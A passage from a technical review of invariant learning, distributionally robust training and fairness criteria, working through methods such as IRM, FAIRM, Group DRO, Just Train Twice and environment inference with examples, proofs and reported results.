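As the example shows, a zero penalty does not guarantee a zero gap in sufficiency, although Creager and colleagues write that the penalty minimises this gap when Φ is a single score. Arjovsky and colleagues give a simpler example, a predictor that always outputs zero, but they expect the loss term to rule it out.

They also constructed a problem in which IRM and the risk-based methods disagree. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

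- X₁ is random noise with variance σ².
- Y is X₁ plus noise with variance σ².
- X₂ is Y plus noise with variance 1.

The value of σ² is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. Regression on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both, so this relationship is invariant. Regression on both variables gives X₂ a coefficient of σ²/(σ² + 1), which is 0.91 in one domain and 0.95 in the other.

The invariant rule has mean squared errors of 10 and 20. The two-variable rule fitted to the noisier domain has errors of about 0.93 and 0.95, which are lower and closer together. Group DRO and REx would therefore favour the rule that uses X₂, and the resulting model would fail in any domain where something else determined X₂. Krueger and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where IRM succeeded and REx did poorly when label noise varied between domains.

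The theoretical guarantee for IRM covers linear problems. With d inputs and r retained dimensions, it requires more than d − r + d/r training domains, which must differ in ways that do not duplicate one another. For example, 100 inputs and 10 retained dimensions require more than 100 domains. Two domains were enough for Colored MNIST in practice, and Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic. Still, the guarantee offers little assurance in fairness work, where the number of social groups is usually small.

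### Equal error rates with different meanings

In conditional adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict an example's domain from its features, while the main network learns features that make this impossible among examples with the same label. Any prediction based on such features has the same distribution in every domain given the label, so it satisfies equalized odds. A model can also satisfy equalized odds when its features reveal the domain, because its error rates can still be equal across domains. If the domain must be unpredictable across all examples, regardless of label, the corresponding fairness criterion is demographic parity.

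A test that works equally well for everyone can satisfy equalized odds but violate sufficiency. Suppose a medical test detects 90% of ill people and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people in each of two groups of 1,000. The disease affects 20% of group A and 60% of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, positive test | 180 | 540 |
| Healthy, positive test | 80 | 40 |
| Ill, negative test | 20 | 60 |
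| Healthy, negative test | 720 | 360 |
| Share of positive tests that are right | 69.2% | 93.1% |
| Share of people with a negative test who are ill | 2.7% | 14.3% |
| Overall error rate | 10% | 10% |

Equalized odds holds, and so does equal risk if risk means the error rate. Sufficiency fails, because a positive test is right about 69% of the time in group A and 93% in group B. Equal risk holds only because the test makes both kinds of error at the same rate. If it detected 80% of ill people instead, equalized odds would still hold, but the overall error rate would be 12% in group A and 16% in group B.

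If the groups are two hospitals, no single set of probabilities based on the test is optimal in both, so IRM would exclude the test result as unstable, even though the test works identically in each. Conditional adversarial training would keep it. The two methods assume that different things stay constant. Equalized odds suits a disease whose signs are the same everywhere but whose prevalence varies, whereas IRM suits cases in which the same features imply the same probability of disease everywhere.

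Liu and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey. They connect equalized odds with label shift (a change in how common each label is), calibration criteria with spurious correlations that change between environments, and equal risk with selection bias that affects whole groups.

### One method with guarantees for both fields

Li and Zhang (2024), in *FAIRM*, developed a method that comes with proofs about both unseen domains and fairness. The name stands for filtration-assisted invariant risk minimisation. The method first discards unstable features, then fits the most accurate predictor to the rest. A set of features Φ passes the filter if, for every permitted classifier u, two averages are the same in all training domains:

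- E[u(Φ(X))·Y], which measures how the classifier's output varies with the label
- E[u(Φ(X))²], which measures the size of the output

The squared error of u is E[Y²] − 2E[u(Φ(X))·Y] + E[u(Φ(X))²]. Only the first term can differ between domains, and it does not depend on u, so the same classifier is optimal in all of them.

The guarantees rest on a diversity condition. Any set of features that fails the filter in some possible domain must already fail it in the training domains. If this holds and some set of features passes, FAIRM recovers the predictor that one would choose with access to every domain. With finite data in a linear model, its extra error in the worst domain is at most of the order of

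(s log p)/N + 1/√N,

where p is the number of inputs, s the number that the ideal predictor uses and N the number of training examples. Li and Zhang proved that no method restricted to invariant features can improve on this rate.

The fairness guarantee is multicalibration, which requires that in every group, including groups absent from training, people who receive a prediction of v have an average outcome of v. Multicalibration is stricter than sufficiency, which does not require a score to equal the observed frequency. The proof assumes that the permitted classifiers include the true expectation of the label given the features.

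The result depends mainly on the diversity condition, which nobody can verify from training data because it concerns unseen domains. The filter is also strict. If the permitted classifiers include a constant, E[u(Φ(X))·Y] can be equal across domains only if the average label is too. In the disease example, the two groups have prevalences of 20% and 60%, so no set of features would then pass.

Li and Zhang tested FAIRM on simulated data and handwritten digits, with no data about people. One test was to distinguish 1s from 7s. Each digit had a frame whose shade matched the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 60% in the other. In a test domain where the shade matched the label 20% of the time, FAIRM had an error rate of 1.48%, compared with 1.53% for ERM and 1.34% for a model without access to the frame.

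FAIRM did better on 0s and 6s, where the frame matched the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 40% in the other, so the correlation changed direction. Its error rate stayed at 0.98% in every test domain, the same as the model without the frame, while ERM's rose to 1.19%. The contrast suggests that training domains may have to differ greatly before the filter removes a shortcut.

### A claimed equivalence between kinds of bias

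Mehta (2025) claims in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* that one can calculate the imbalance between groups that would do as much harm as a given spurious correlation. When both labels are equally common, a correlation of strength α would correspond to an imbalance of (1 + α)/(1 − α) to 1. Developers could then predict worst-group accuracy from the data and use remedies for one problem on another.

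The argument measures bias by the conditional mutual information

B = I(Ŷ; A | Y),

which is how much the attribute reveals about the prediction once the label is known. According to the main theorem, if a model has nearly the same B on two problems whose inputs overlap enough, its worst-group accuracy is nearly the same too.

This cannot be right, because B is zero exactly when equalized odds holds, whatever the error rates. Suppose a model is 95% accurate in every group on one problem and 60% accurate in every group on another. B is zero for both, so the theorem implies equal worst-group accuracy, but the two differ by 35 points. The overlap condition does not exclude this case. The inputs for each label can overlap by as much as 65%, and Mehta puts the usual threshold at 20%.

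The error enters at the first step of the proof, which cites Fano's inequality for an upper bound on worst-group error:

worst-group error ≤ (H(Y | A) + B)/log 2,

where H(Y | A) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the attribute is known. Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on error, since no predictor can avoid mistakes when the available information leaves the label uncertain. It cannot show that a particular model makes few mistakes. On the Waterbirds training set, a model that answers "landbird" every time has B = 0, and the formula limits its worst-group error to about 24%. Its actual error on waterbirds is 100%.

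The conversion formula is arithmetically correct but has no bearing on accuracy. Mehta defines α as P(A = 1 | Y = 1) − P(A = 1 | Y = 0). In Waterbirds, about 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds are on water, so α is 0.90 and the formula gives 19. The full version also multiplies by the ratio of waterbirds to landbirds, which gives 5.7. This is the number of waterbirds on water (1,057) divided by the number of landbirds on water (184). The formula describes the same dataset in two ways and does not imply that a different dataset with that imbalance would do equal harm.

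Mehta reports that experiments on six datasets confirm the theory, but the numbers are hard to reconcile. One comparison pairs a correlation of 0.95 with an imbalance of 10 to 1, but the formula gives 39 to 1. Even if 0.95 meant the share of examples in which colour matches the label, the ratio would be 19 to 1. Another lists a 5.1-point difference in worst-group accuracy between CelebA and CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, but the paper's baseline scores for these datasets differ by at least 10.1 points under every method.

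The baselines are also weak. Group DRO reaches 73.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in Mehta's results, compared with 84.6% in Creager and colleagues' results and 86.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' one-pass experiment.

The transfer experiments raise the most doubt. Mehta reports applying models trained on one problem to another without further training. A Group DRO model trained on CelebA supposedly reached 77.8% worst-group accuracy on Adult, a dataset of census records. The theorem assumes that both problems have the same kind of input, and the paper does not explain how a network trained on photographs of faces could process census data.

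## Theory and tests of removing group information from a model

A model cannot use the attribute A as a shortcut if the features Z that it computes from an input contain no information about A. Researchers in fairness, domain generalisation and OOD detection have all tried to train such models. The goal has two versions. Marginal invariance requires Z to be independent of A across all examples, while label-conditional invariance requires this independence among examples with the same true label Y.

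Three techniques are common. One is adversarial training, described above, in which a second network tries to recover the attribute from Z. Distribution matching replaces that network with a penalty on the distance between the groups' features. A popular distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD),

MMD = max over functions ω of (E[ω(Z) | A = 0] − E[ω(Z) | A = 1]),

which is zero only for identical distributions if the class of functions ω is rich enough. Normalising flows are invertible transformations whose output has a probability density that one can calculate. Researchers fit the density of each group and train the flows to map both groups onto the same distribution. Knowing the densities also lets them calculate a limit on how accurately any adversary could recover the attribute.

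### What each kind of invariance guarantees

Medical image models often encode a patient's sex or race although nobody trained them to, which has raised the concern that they use this information as a shortcut. In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue that removing it can itself create bias. Their argument starts from two short proofs.

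Suppose the model's score is R = h(Z), where h does not use the attribute. For any set S of scores, let h⁻¹(S) be the set of features that h maps into S. Under marginal invariance,

P(R ∈ S | A = a) = P(Z ∈ h⁻¹(S) | A = a) = P(Z ∈ h⁻¹(S)).

The last expression does not depend on a, so the scores have the same distribution in every group. So do the decisions, if everyone faces the same threshold. That is demographic parity. Under label-conditional invariance, the same steps work within each label:

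P(R ∈ S | A = a, Y = y) = P(Z ∈ h⁻¹(S) | Y = y).

That is equalized odds.

The two kinds of invariance conflict when prevalence differs. If π_a is the prevalence in group a, the features in that group have the distribution

P(Z | A = a) = π_a P(Z | Y = 1, A = a) + (1 − π_a) P(Z | Y = 0, A = a).

If a disease looks the same in both groups but is more common in one, features that reveal the disease also reveal something about the group. In the earlier medical test example, 26% of group A and 58% of group B tested positive, so a positive result makes it more likely that the patient belongs to group B. The test therefore violates marginal invariance but satisfies label-conditional invariance.

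If prevalence later changes but the disease still looks the same, the distributions within each label don't change, so label-conditional invariance still holds. Marginal invariance is generally lost, because the weights π_a and 1 − π_a in the formula have changed.

### The cost of demographic parity

An older result, which Parikh and colleagues use, limits how accurate a model can be under demographic parity. Let e_a be the error rate in group a, and let q be the share of people who receive a positive prediction, which parity makes equal in both groups. The share of positive predictions can differ from the share of positive labels only through errors, so |q − π_a| ≤ e_a. Therefore

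|π_0 − π_1| ≤ |π_0 − q| + |q − π_1| ≤ e_0 + e_1.

With the prevalences from the medical test example, 20% in group A and 60% in group B, the two error rates must add up to at least 40 percentage points. The model can only choose how to divide them:

| Positive predictions in each group | Lowest possible error in group A | Lowest possible error in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 40% |
| 40% | 20% | 20% |
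| 60% | 40% | 0% |

In the middle row, if each group has 1,000 people, the model wrongly flags 200 healthy people in group A and misses 200 of the 600 ill people in group B. It detects every case in group A but only two thirds of those in group B, so it satisfies demographic parity but has an equalized-odds gap of 33 points. The medical test, which is not constrained to satisfy parity, has an error rate of 10% in each group.

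### Tests on tabular data and chest X-rays

Parikh and colleagues trained models on five tabular datasets (1,800 runs) and two chest X-ray tasks (60 runs). The tabular tasks were predicting income (Adult), occupation (a Dutch census), violent crime in US communities, credit default in Taiwan and reoffending (COMPAS). The group attribute was sex in most tasks, race in COMPAS and racial composition in the crime data. To measure how much group information remained, they trained separate classifiers, called probes, to recover the attribute from the features.

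The results below come from data with half the positive examples removed from the lower-prevalence group. After this removal, 6% of women and 31% of men in the Adult training data had a high income. Each cell gives results for ordinary training, marginal invariance and label-conditional invariance, in that order. Both kinds of invariance were imposed using flows. All values are on a scale from 0 to 1. The calibration gap is the difference between groups in how far the average prediction falls short of the average outcome.

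| Task | AUROC | Equalized-odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 | 0.02 / 0.23 / 0.15 |
| Dutch census | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 | 0.22 / 0.44 / 0.23 |
| Crime | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.28 | 0.23 / 0.55 / 0.29 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.01 | 0.08 / 0.11 / 0.09 |
| COMPAS | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 | 0.13 / 0.24 / 0.20 |
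| X-ray: oedema | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.10 / 0.07 |
| X-ray: enlarged heart | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.09 / 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.07 / 0.05 |

On the Adult dataset, marginal invariance raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.28 to 0.40 and lowered AUROC from 0.89 to 0.79. Label-conditional invariance reduced the gap to 0.08, with an AUROC of 0.86. Marginal invariance did achieve demographic parity, with a gap of at most 0.05 on every task.

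The label-conditional results on tabular data need some caution because they disagree with the results for each random seed in the paper's appendix, which are supposedly from the same experiment. In the per-seed results, the label-conditional gaps on Adult are 0.41, 0.41 and 0.48. On the Dutch census they are 0.06 or 0.07, slightly worse than with ordinary training. A probe could still recover sex within each label on Adult with an AUROC of about 0.8, so those models had not achieved the invariance. The discrepancy doesn't affect the proofs, but it casts doubt on how reliably the method works in practice. For marginal invariance, the two sets of results agree.

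The results also depend on the classification threshold. The table uses the threshold that best separated positive from negative cases on validation data. With a threshold of 0.5, the equalized-odds gap on Adult was 0.39 for ordinary training and 0.06 for marginal invariance, because the model trained with marginal invariance made very few positive predictions. On the Dutch census, marginal invariance had the largest gap at both thresholds.

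In another test, Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal prevalence across groups, then evaluated them without retraining on data where prevalence differed increasingly between groups. With marginal invariance, the demographic-parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19. With label-conditional invariance, the equalized-odds gap went from 0.05 to 0.03, as the theory predicts.

### Where removal failed

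Marginal invariance sometimes made error rates more equal, reducing the equalized-odds gap on COMPAS and on both X-ray tasks. In theory, a useful model cannot have both demographic parity and equalized odds when prevalence differs between groups, but a model that starts with a large equalized-odds gap can still end up with a smaller one. On the X-ray tasks, a medium-strength marginal penalty left gaps of 0.02 and 0.01, about as small as those from the strongest label-conditional training. A stronger marginal penalty made the gaps larger again, perhaps because it overcorrected.

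Label-conditional invariance failed on the crime data, where the gap rose from 0.20 to 0.28. That test set has just 400 rows, and results varied widely between seeds.

Some techniques did not remove the information. After adversarial training on the X-rays, probes still recovered sex with an AUROC of about 0.95, compared with 0.98 after ordinary training. The label-conditional version of adversarial training did no better. Parikh and colleagues also tried 51 configurations of various methods on the oedema task, with one seed each. One method looked successful with linear probes, but nonlinear probes recovered sex with an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.91. An MMD penalty on features with only two dimensions brought probes close to chance but made diagnosis somewhat worse.

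Small fairness gaps are therefore poor evidence that a method removed the attribute. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies reported benefits because the methods in those studies removed only part of the information, and this partial removal may have mildly constrained the model. Their own flows also left some of the information behind, since probes still predicted the attribute with AUROCs of about 0.6 on the X-rays.

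Both kinds of invariance damaged calibration. Under marginal invariance, the average predicted risk of oedema was 6.9 percentage points too high for women and 3.2 points too low for men. Label-conditional invariance reduced these errors to 5.0 and 2.3 points, but ordinary training had errors of 0.0 and 1.3 points. On Adult, women with higher scores under marginal invariance were barely more likely to have a high income.

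Label-conditional invariance also causes a problem when patients with the same label differ between groups. If one group's cases are more severe on average, for example, matching the groups' features gives the same features to patients with different severity. A doctor could then no longer infer severity from the score in the same way for both groups.

### The same problem in domain adaptation and OOD detection

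Domain adaptation is similar to domain generalisation, but the model also trains on unlabelled examples from the new domain. A common approach is to learn features that have the same distribution in both domains and predict well in the labelled one. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) showed in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that such features do not guarantee good predictions in the new domain.

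In their counterexample, inputs x in the old domain are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −1/2. In the new domain they are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 3/2. The rule "1 if x is between −1/2 and 3/2" is perfect in both. A feature equal to x + 1 in the old domain and x − 1 in the new one matches perfectly across domains, since it is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in each. But the label is 1 when the feature is above 1/2 in the old domain and below 1/2 in the new one, so any classifier that uses only this feature is wrong in exactly one domain at every point. Its two error rates add up to 100%, so reducing its error in the old domain increases it in the new one.

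In this example, half the labels are positive in each domain, so matching features can fail even when the label shares are equal. When the shares differ, a model with perfectly matched features must make errors in at least one domain. Zhao and colleagues proved a lower bound on the combined error of the two domains. As *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) restates it, if the features match perfectly and the error in the old domain is zero, the error in the new one is at least half the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the label distributions. The bound for demographic parity also applies, with domains in place of social groups, and is simpler to calculate. If 20% of labels are positive in the old domain and 60% in the new one, a model with matched features and no errors in the old domain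 must get at least 40% of the new examples wrong.

Zhao and colleagues' bound becomes zero when the two domains have the same label shares, so *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning* (2021) points out that it cannot explain failures like the counterexample. Zhao and colleagues' experiments on digit datasets support the bound where the shares differ. According to *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018), accuracy in the new domain rose quickly and then fell as training continued, while accuracy in the old domain kept improving. The effect was stronger when label shares differed more.

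Switching to label-conditional invariance is harder here than in fairness, because it requires labels for the new domain, which are exactly what is missing.

Zhang and Ranganath (2023) made a similar argument about backgrounds in OOD detection in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*. If the background nearly determines the label in training, features that are independent of the background can contain almost nothing about the label. In the Waterbirds training data, the share of waterbirds differs by 83.6 points between the two backgrounds, so under marginal invariance a model's error rates on the two backgrounds must add up to at least 83.6 points. A model that always answers "landbird" has a total of 86.8, which is only slightly higher. Features with so little information about the label are unlikely to help a detector distinguish a boat from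 a gull.

Their solution is to reweight the training data before asking for independence. Each example gets the weight

P(Y = y) / P(Y = y | A = a).

A waterbird on land counts about 14.7 times, and a landbird on land about 0.78 times. In the weighted data, 23.2% of the birds on each background are waterbirds, so the bound falls to zero and independence no longer requires the model to discard information about the bird.

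Zhang and Ranganath ask for both kinds of invariance in the weighted data, since a feature can be marginally invariant and still reveal the background when combined with the label. Suppose that both kinds of bird are equally common on each background, and that a feature records whether the bird matches its background. The feature is independent of the background overall, but if you know that the bird is a waterbird, you can work out its background exactly from the feature.

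### Causal and anticausal prediction

The kind of independence to require of a model depends on how the data arose. Prediction is anticausal if the label causes the input, as when pneumonia causes shadows on an X-ray, and causal if the input causes the label, as when the text of a product review leads readers to vote it helpful.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from the requirement that a prediction should stay the same if the attribute had been different and everything else had not. Nobody can observe this directly, because each example has only one attribute value. They therefore worked out what it implies for data that one can observe:

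- In anticausal prediction, the predictions are independent of the attribute given the label, which is equalized odds.
- In causal prediction where a hidden common cause links the attribute and the label, the predictions are independent of the attribute overall, which is demographic parity.
- In causal prediction where the link comes only from how people selected the data, the predictions are independent of the attribute given the label. This case also requires that the part of the input affected by the attribute adds nothing useful about the label.

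In the second case, suppose the attribute is whether a review is positive, and the model should predict helpful votes from the quality of the writing. Book buyers write more positive reviews and also vote more generously. Even if quality and positivity are unrelated overall, a badly written review with many votes probably got them because it was about a book, so it is also more likely to be positive. Fixing the label, here the number of votes, therefore creates a correlation between quality and positivity, and a penalty for label-conditional dependence would discourage the model from using quality.

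Veitch and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews with BERT, a language model. In the anticausal task, the model predicted whether a product was in the clothing category, with positivity as the attribute. The marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives, although it was meant to make them less sensitive. In both causal and anticausal tasks, the penalty that matched the causal structure gave the best accuracy when the correlation changed. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a model can satisfy the right one and still respond to the attribute.

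For anticausal tasks, Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, connected equalized odds to performance in new domains. Suppose a new domain changes only how often each attribute value occurs with each label. If L(a, y) is the average loss on examples with attribute a and label y, the risk in the new domain is

Σ_y P(y) Σ_a P_new(A = a | Y = y) L(a, y).

If the scores satisfy equalized odds, L(a, y) is the same for every a. Because the new probabilities add up to 1 for each label, they then have no effect on the result, and the model's risk is the same in every such domain. Makar and D'Amour also proved that, if the input fully reveals the features that depend on the label alone, the best model with this property satisfies equalized odds, and that it violates demographic parity whenever the attribute and the label are correlated.

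They tested this on chest X-rays selected so that 90% of the pneumonia patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. An ordinary network relied on sex and did much worse when the correlation weakened or reversed. A marginal MMD penalty made the network rely on sex in the opposite direction, because the network had to lower women's scores to make the averages equal. The label-conditional penalty worked better but still left some reliance on sex. Its estimates were unstable because each training batch held only 64 images. About 19 of these showed pneumonia, and about two of those 19 came from men.

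The most robust method combined a marginal penalty with reweighting, using the same weights as Zhang and Ranganath. It also came closest to equalized odds, although it was less accurate on data like the training set. But reweighting gives very rare groups very large weights, which makes training unstable.

### When removal can improve accuracy

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, ask when removing an attribute can make predictions better rather than just more equal. They call removal effective if ordinary training would have encoded the attribute, and harmless if it discards nothing that helps on the test data. In their idealised setting, ordinary training encodes the attribute only if it helps to predict the label beyond what the core features provide. If the training and test data have the same distribution,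 the attribute then helps on the test data too, so removal cannot be both effective and harmless. Any benefit must therefore come from a difference between the two distributions.

They distinguish three sources of bias. Groups can differ in how common the disease is (prevalence), how it appears (presentation) or how doctors label it (annotation). In 660 training runs on chest X-rays, skin images and eye scans, they introduced each bias into one group and tested on unaltered data. Adversarially removing group information helped the disadvantaged group only when the bias was in presentation and group membership was easy to detect from the images. When group membership was hard to detect, removal made predictions worse for both groups. Without any introduced bias, removal never clearly helped.

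This fits the bound above, because a difference in presentation leaves prevalence equal across groups, so marginal invariance need not reduce accuracy. However, adversarial training failed in the X-ray experiments of Parikh and colleagues, which complicates the comparison because Jones and colleagues may also have tested only partial removal of group information.

Knowing that a task is anticausal does not settle the choice of criterion either. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that in anticausal tasks, the most accurate possible model is guaranteed to satisfy equalized odds only if the groups differ in prevalence alone and the model does not use group membership. If the disease also looks different across groups, as heart conditions do in the electrocardiograms of children and adults,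 unequal error rates may reflect a real difference in how hard the disease is to diagnose. When several parts of the process change at once, the only predictors guaranteed to be both fair and robust are insufficient or trivial, according to *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022).

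## Controlled experiments on protecting groups that nobody has labelled

Group DRO, IRM and methods that remove an attribute from a model's features all need to know which group or domain each training example belongs to. In fairness work, laws and privacy concerns often rule this out. US credit rules generally forbid lenders to ask about an applicant's race, religion or sex but still require them to lend fairly, as Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*. In other fields, people may not know which attribute matters. Ye, Jiang and colleagues give the example of MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays in which hospital tags, strips and medical devices may correlate with the diagnosis but have no labels.

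Researchers in fairness and in domain generalisation found similar ways to protect unlabelled groups. A model has higher losses on a group it fits poorly, so researchers can use its errors to find the examples that need more attention.

### Training on the highest losses

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied services that retrain on data from their users. If a service works badly for a group, members leave, the group contributes less data, and the next model works even worse for those who remain. In a simulation, two groups started with equal numbers and similar accuracy. Chance fluctuations then led ERM to favour one of them, and on most runs accuracy for the other fell rapidly after about 300 rounds of retraining.

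Their remedy was a form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) that needs no group labels. It minimises the highest loss over all reweighted versions of the training data within a distance r, measured as the average of (weight − 1)². Giving the members of a separate group a weight of 1/α, where α is the group's share of the data, and everyone else a weight of zero produces a reweighted version containing only that group. If α_min is the share of the smallest group and r is (1/α_min − 1)², no group's loss can exceed the highest loss. Minimising the highest loss therefore limits the loss of every group without identifying any of them. The value of r is 16 for a smallest group of 20% and 81 for one of 10%.

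In practice, the method ignores examples whose loss ℓ is below a threshold η and minimises the average of (ℓ − η)² over the rest. In the simulation, this kept the minority's accuracy at about 80%.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested text autocompletion on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Crowd workers retyped tweets using models trained with ERM or DRO, then rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used 1,000 responses to simulate how the number of users would change over time. DRO raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70% to 85%, with slight losses for Standard American English. The workers were copying tweets chosen for them, so this is indirect evidence of how speakers of either dialect would respond.

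An objective that emphasises high-loss examples also emphasises mislabelled ones. It can also emphasise a few difficult cases within a group on which the model already performs well. Hashimoto and colleagues considered their method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, where the groups it implicitly protects may differ from those that have suffered discrimination.

Lahoti and colleagues tried to avoid the problem of mislabelled examples by limiting which ones could gain weight. In their method, adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), a second model f assigns a weight to each example from its input and label:

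λᵢ = 1 + n·f(xᵢ, yᵢ)/Σⱼ f(xⱼ, yⱼ).

The second model is trained to maximise the weighted loss while the main model is trained to minimise it. A linear f worked best in the experiments. Such a model can raise the weights in a whole region of the data, but it cannot easily pick out scattered errors. The method can therefore help a group only if its members are recognisable to some extent from the other inputs and the labels.

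Compared with ordinary training, Lahoti and colleagues' method raised the lowest AUROC of any protected group from 0.867 to 0.881 on the Adult census data and from 0.790 to 0.798 on law-school admissions. On COMPAS, the reoffending data, it fell from 0.674 to 0.658. A linear model could predict race from the remaining data with 90% accuracy on Adult and 94% on the law-school data, but only 61% on COMPAS, whose labels are also known to be noisy. Hashimoto and colleagues' version of DRO did worse than ordinary training on all three datasets, scoring 0.572 on COMPAS. The gains from Lahoti and colleagues' method are modest, but they chose their settings by overall AUROC and didn't consult group labels at any stage, whereas most later methods do.

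### Training a second model on the first one's mistakes

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) proposed a simpler procedure in *Just Train Twice*. They first train a model with ERM for a limited time and collect the training examples that it misclassifies, the error set E. They then train a new model that gives those examples a higher weight λ:

minimise over f: λ·Σ_{i in E} ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + Σ_{i not in E} ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

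Training of the first model has to stop early, because a large network trained to the end would fit every training example and leave the error set empty.

They tested Just Train Twice on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether a second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" often appear in contradictions. In CivilComments, the task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and toxicity correlates with mentions of groups such as Muslims or women. On average, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and Group DRO. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 81.1%, compared with 88.9% for Group DRO. Average accuracy fell by about 4 points across the four datasets.

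Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to examine the error set for Waterbirds. They report how over-represented each group was, and multiplying by its share of the training data gives the make-up of the set:

| Group | Share of training data | Over-representation in error set | Share of error set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 15.92 times | 19% |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 6.97 times | 27% |
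| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 2.40 times | 53% |
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 0.02 times | 1% |

More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, which the background rule classifies correctly. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first model misclassifies them because waterbirds are rare. Removing these images from the set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the set with a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86.0%. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from balancing the two classes rather than from finding exceptions to the shortcut.

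They also compared the method with a form of DRO that minimises the average loss on a fixed fraction of the training examples, those with the highest losses. DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.9% on Waterbirds. It recalculates which examples to emphasise at each step, and the share of waterbirds on land among them varied between about 1% and 10% during training. Updating the error set of Just Train Twice every 10 passes through the data also lowered its worst-group accuracy, to 77.1%, but updating it every 50 passes did not.

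### Environment inference

Creager and colleagues use a model's errors to create domains. Their method, environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), has three steps.

1. Train a reference model, usually with ERM, and freeze it.
2. Give each training example i a probability qᵢ of belonging to the first of two environments, and 1 − qᵢ of belonging to the second. Adjust these probabilities to maximise the IRM penalty of the frozen model.
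3. Divide the examples according to these probabilities and train a new model from scratch, with IRM or Group DRO, on the resulting environments.

Ordinary IRM takes the domains as fixed and changes the model to reduce the penalty. The second step of EIIL does the reverse, so it looks for the division of the data in which the reference model's features are least stable. For environment e, the quantity it maximises is

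‖∇_w R̃_e(w·Φ) at w = 1‖, where R̃_e(Φ) = (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ(e) ℓ(Φ(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Colored MNIST shows why this can work. Suppose the reference model uses only colour. One division that maximally violates invariance puts images whose colour matches the label in one environment and the rest in a second. Green digits then always have label 1 in the first environment and label 0 in the second, so the share of positive labels among them differs by 100 percentage points. In the original training domains, where colour matches the label 80% and 90% of the time, the difference is 10 points. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both inferred environments, so invariant learning favours shape over colour.

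Creager and colleagues acknowledge that this is not the only division that achieves the maximum. Putting all positive examples in one environment and all negative ones in the other also achieves it, whatever feature the reference model uses. No useful feature, including the core feature, is invariant across those two environments, so the objective alone does not guarantee a helpful split.

They tested EIIL on four datasets. The last column gives the result of a method that had access to environment or group labels.

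| Dataset and measure | ERM | EIIL | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% (IRM) |
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% (Group DRO) |
| Adult-Confounded, accuracy | 31.1% | 78.8% | not tested |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% (Group DRO) |

On Colored MNIST, EIIL's lead over IRM is small compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 2.7 and 2.3 points). But EIIL matched IRM without the domain labels that IRM needs, which is a strong result. A model trained on greyscale images reached 72.6% accuracy, and ARL reached 20.7%.

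Another method, Learning from Failure, scored 90.0% on the same test, higher than any classifier that uses shape alone can score. Its accuracy on the training data was only 15.0%, because it had learned to predict the opposite of what colour suggested. This worked on the test set because the correlation was reversed there.

For Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues trained the reference model for one pass through the data, and longer training gave worse results. This fits the earlier finding that a network nearly follows the background rule after one pass, so its errors are mostly exceptions to the rule. Accordingly, most images from both minority groups fell into the same inferred environment.

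Creager and colleagues built Adult-Confounded from the Adult data to test reliance on group membership. They resampled the data so that 94% of men and 6% of women had a high income in training, then reversed these figures in the test set. They defined four groups by race and sex, but the shares do not differ by race, so only sex acts as a shortcut. ARL reached 61.3% test accuracy, well above ERM but below EIIL.

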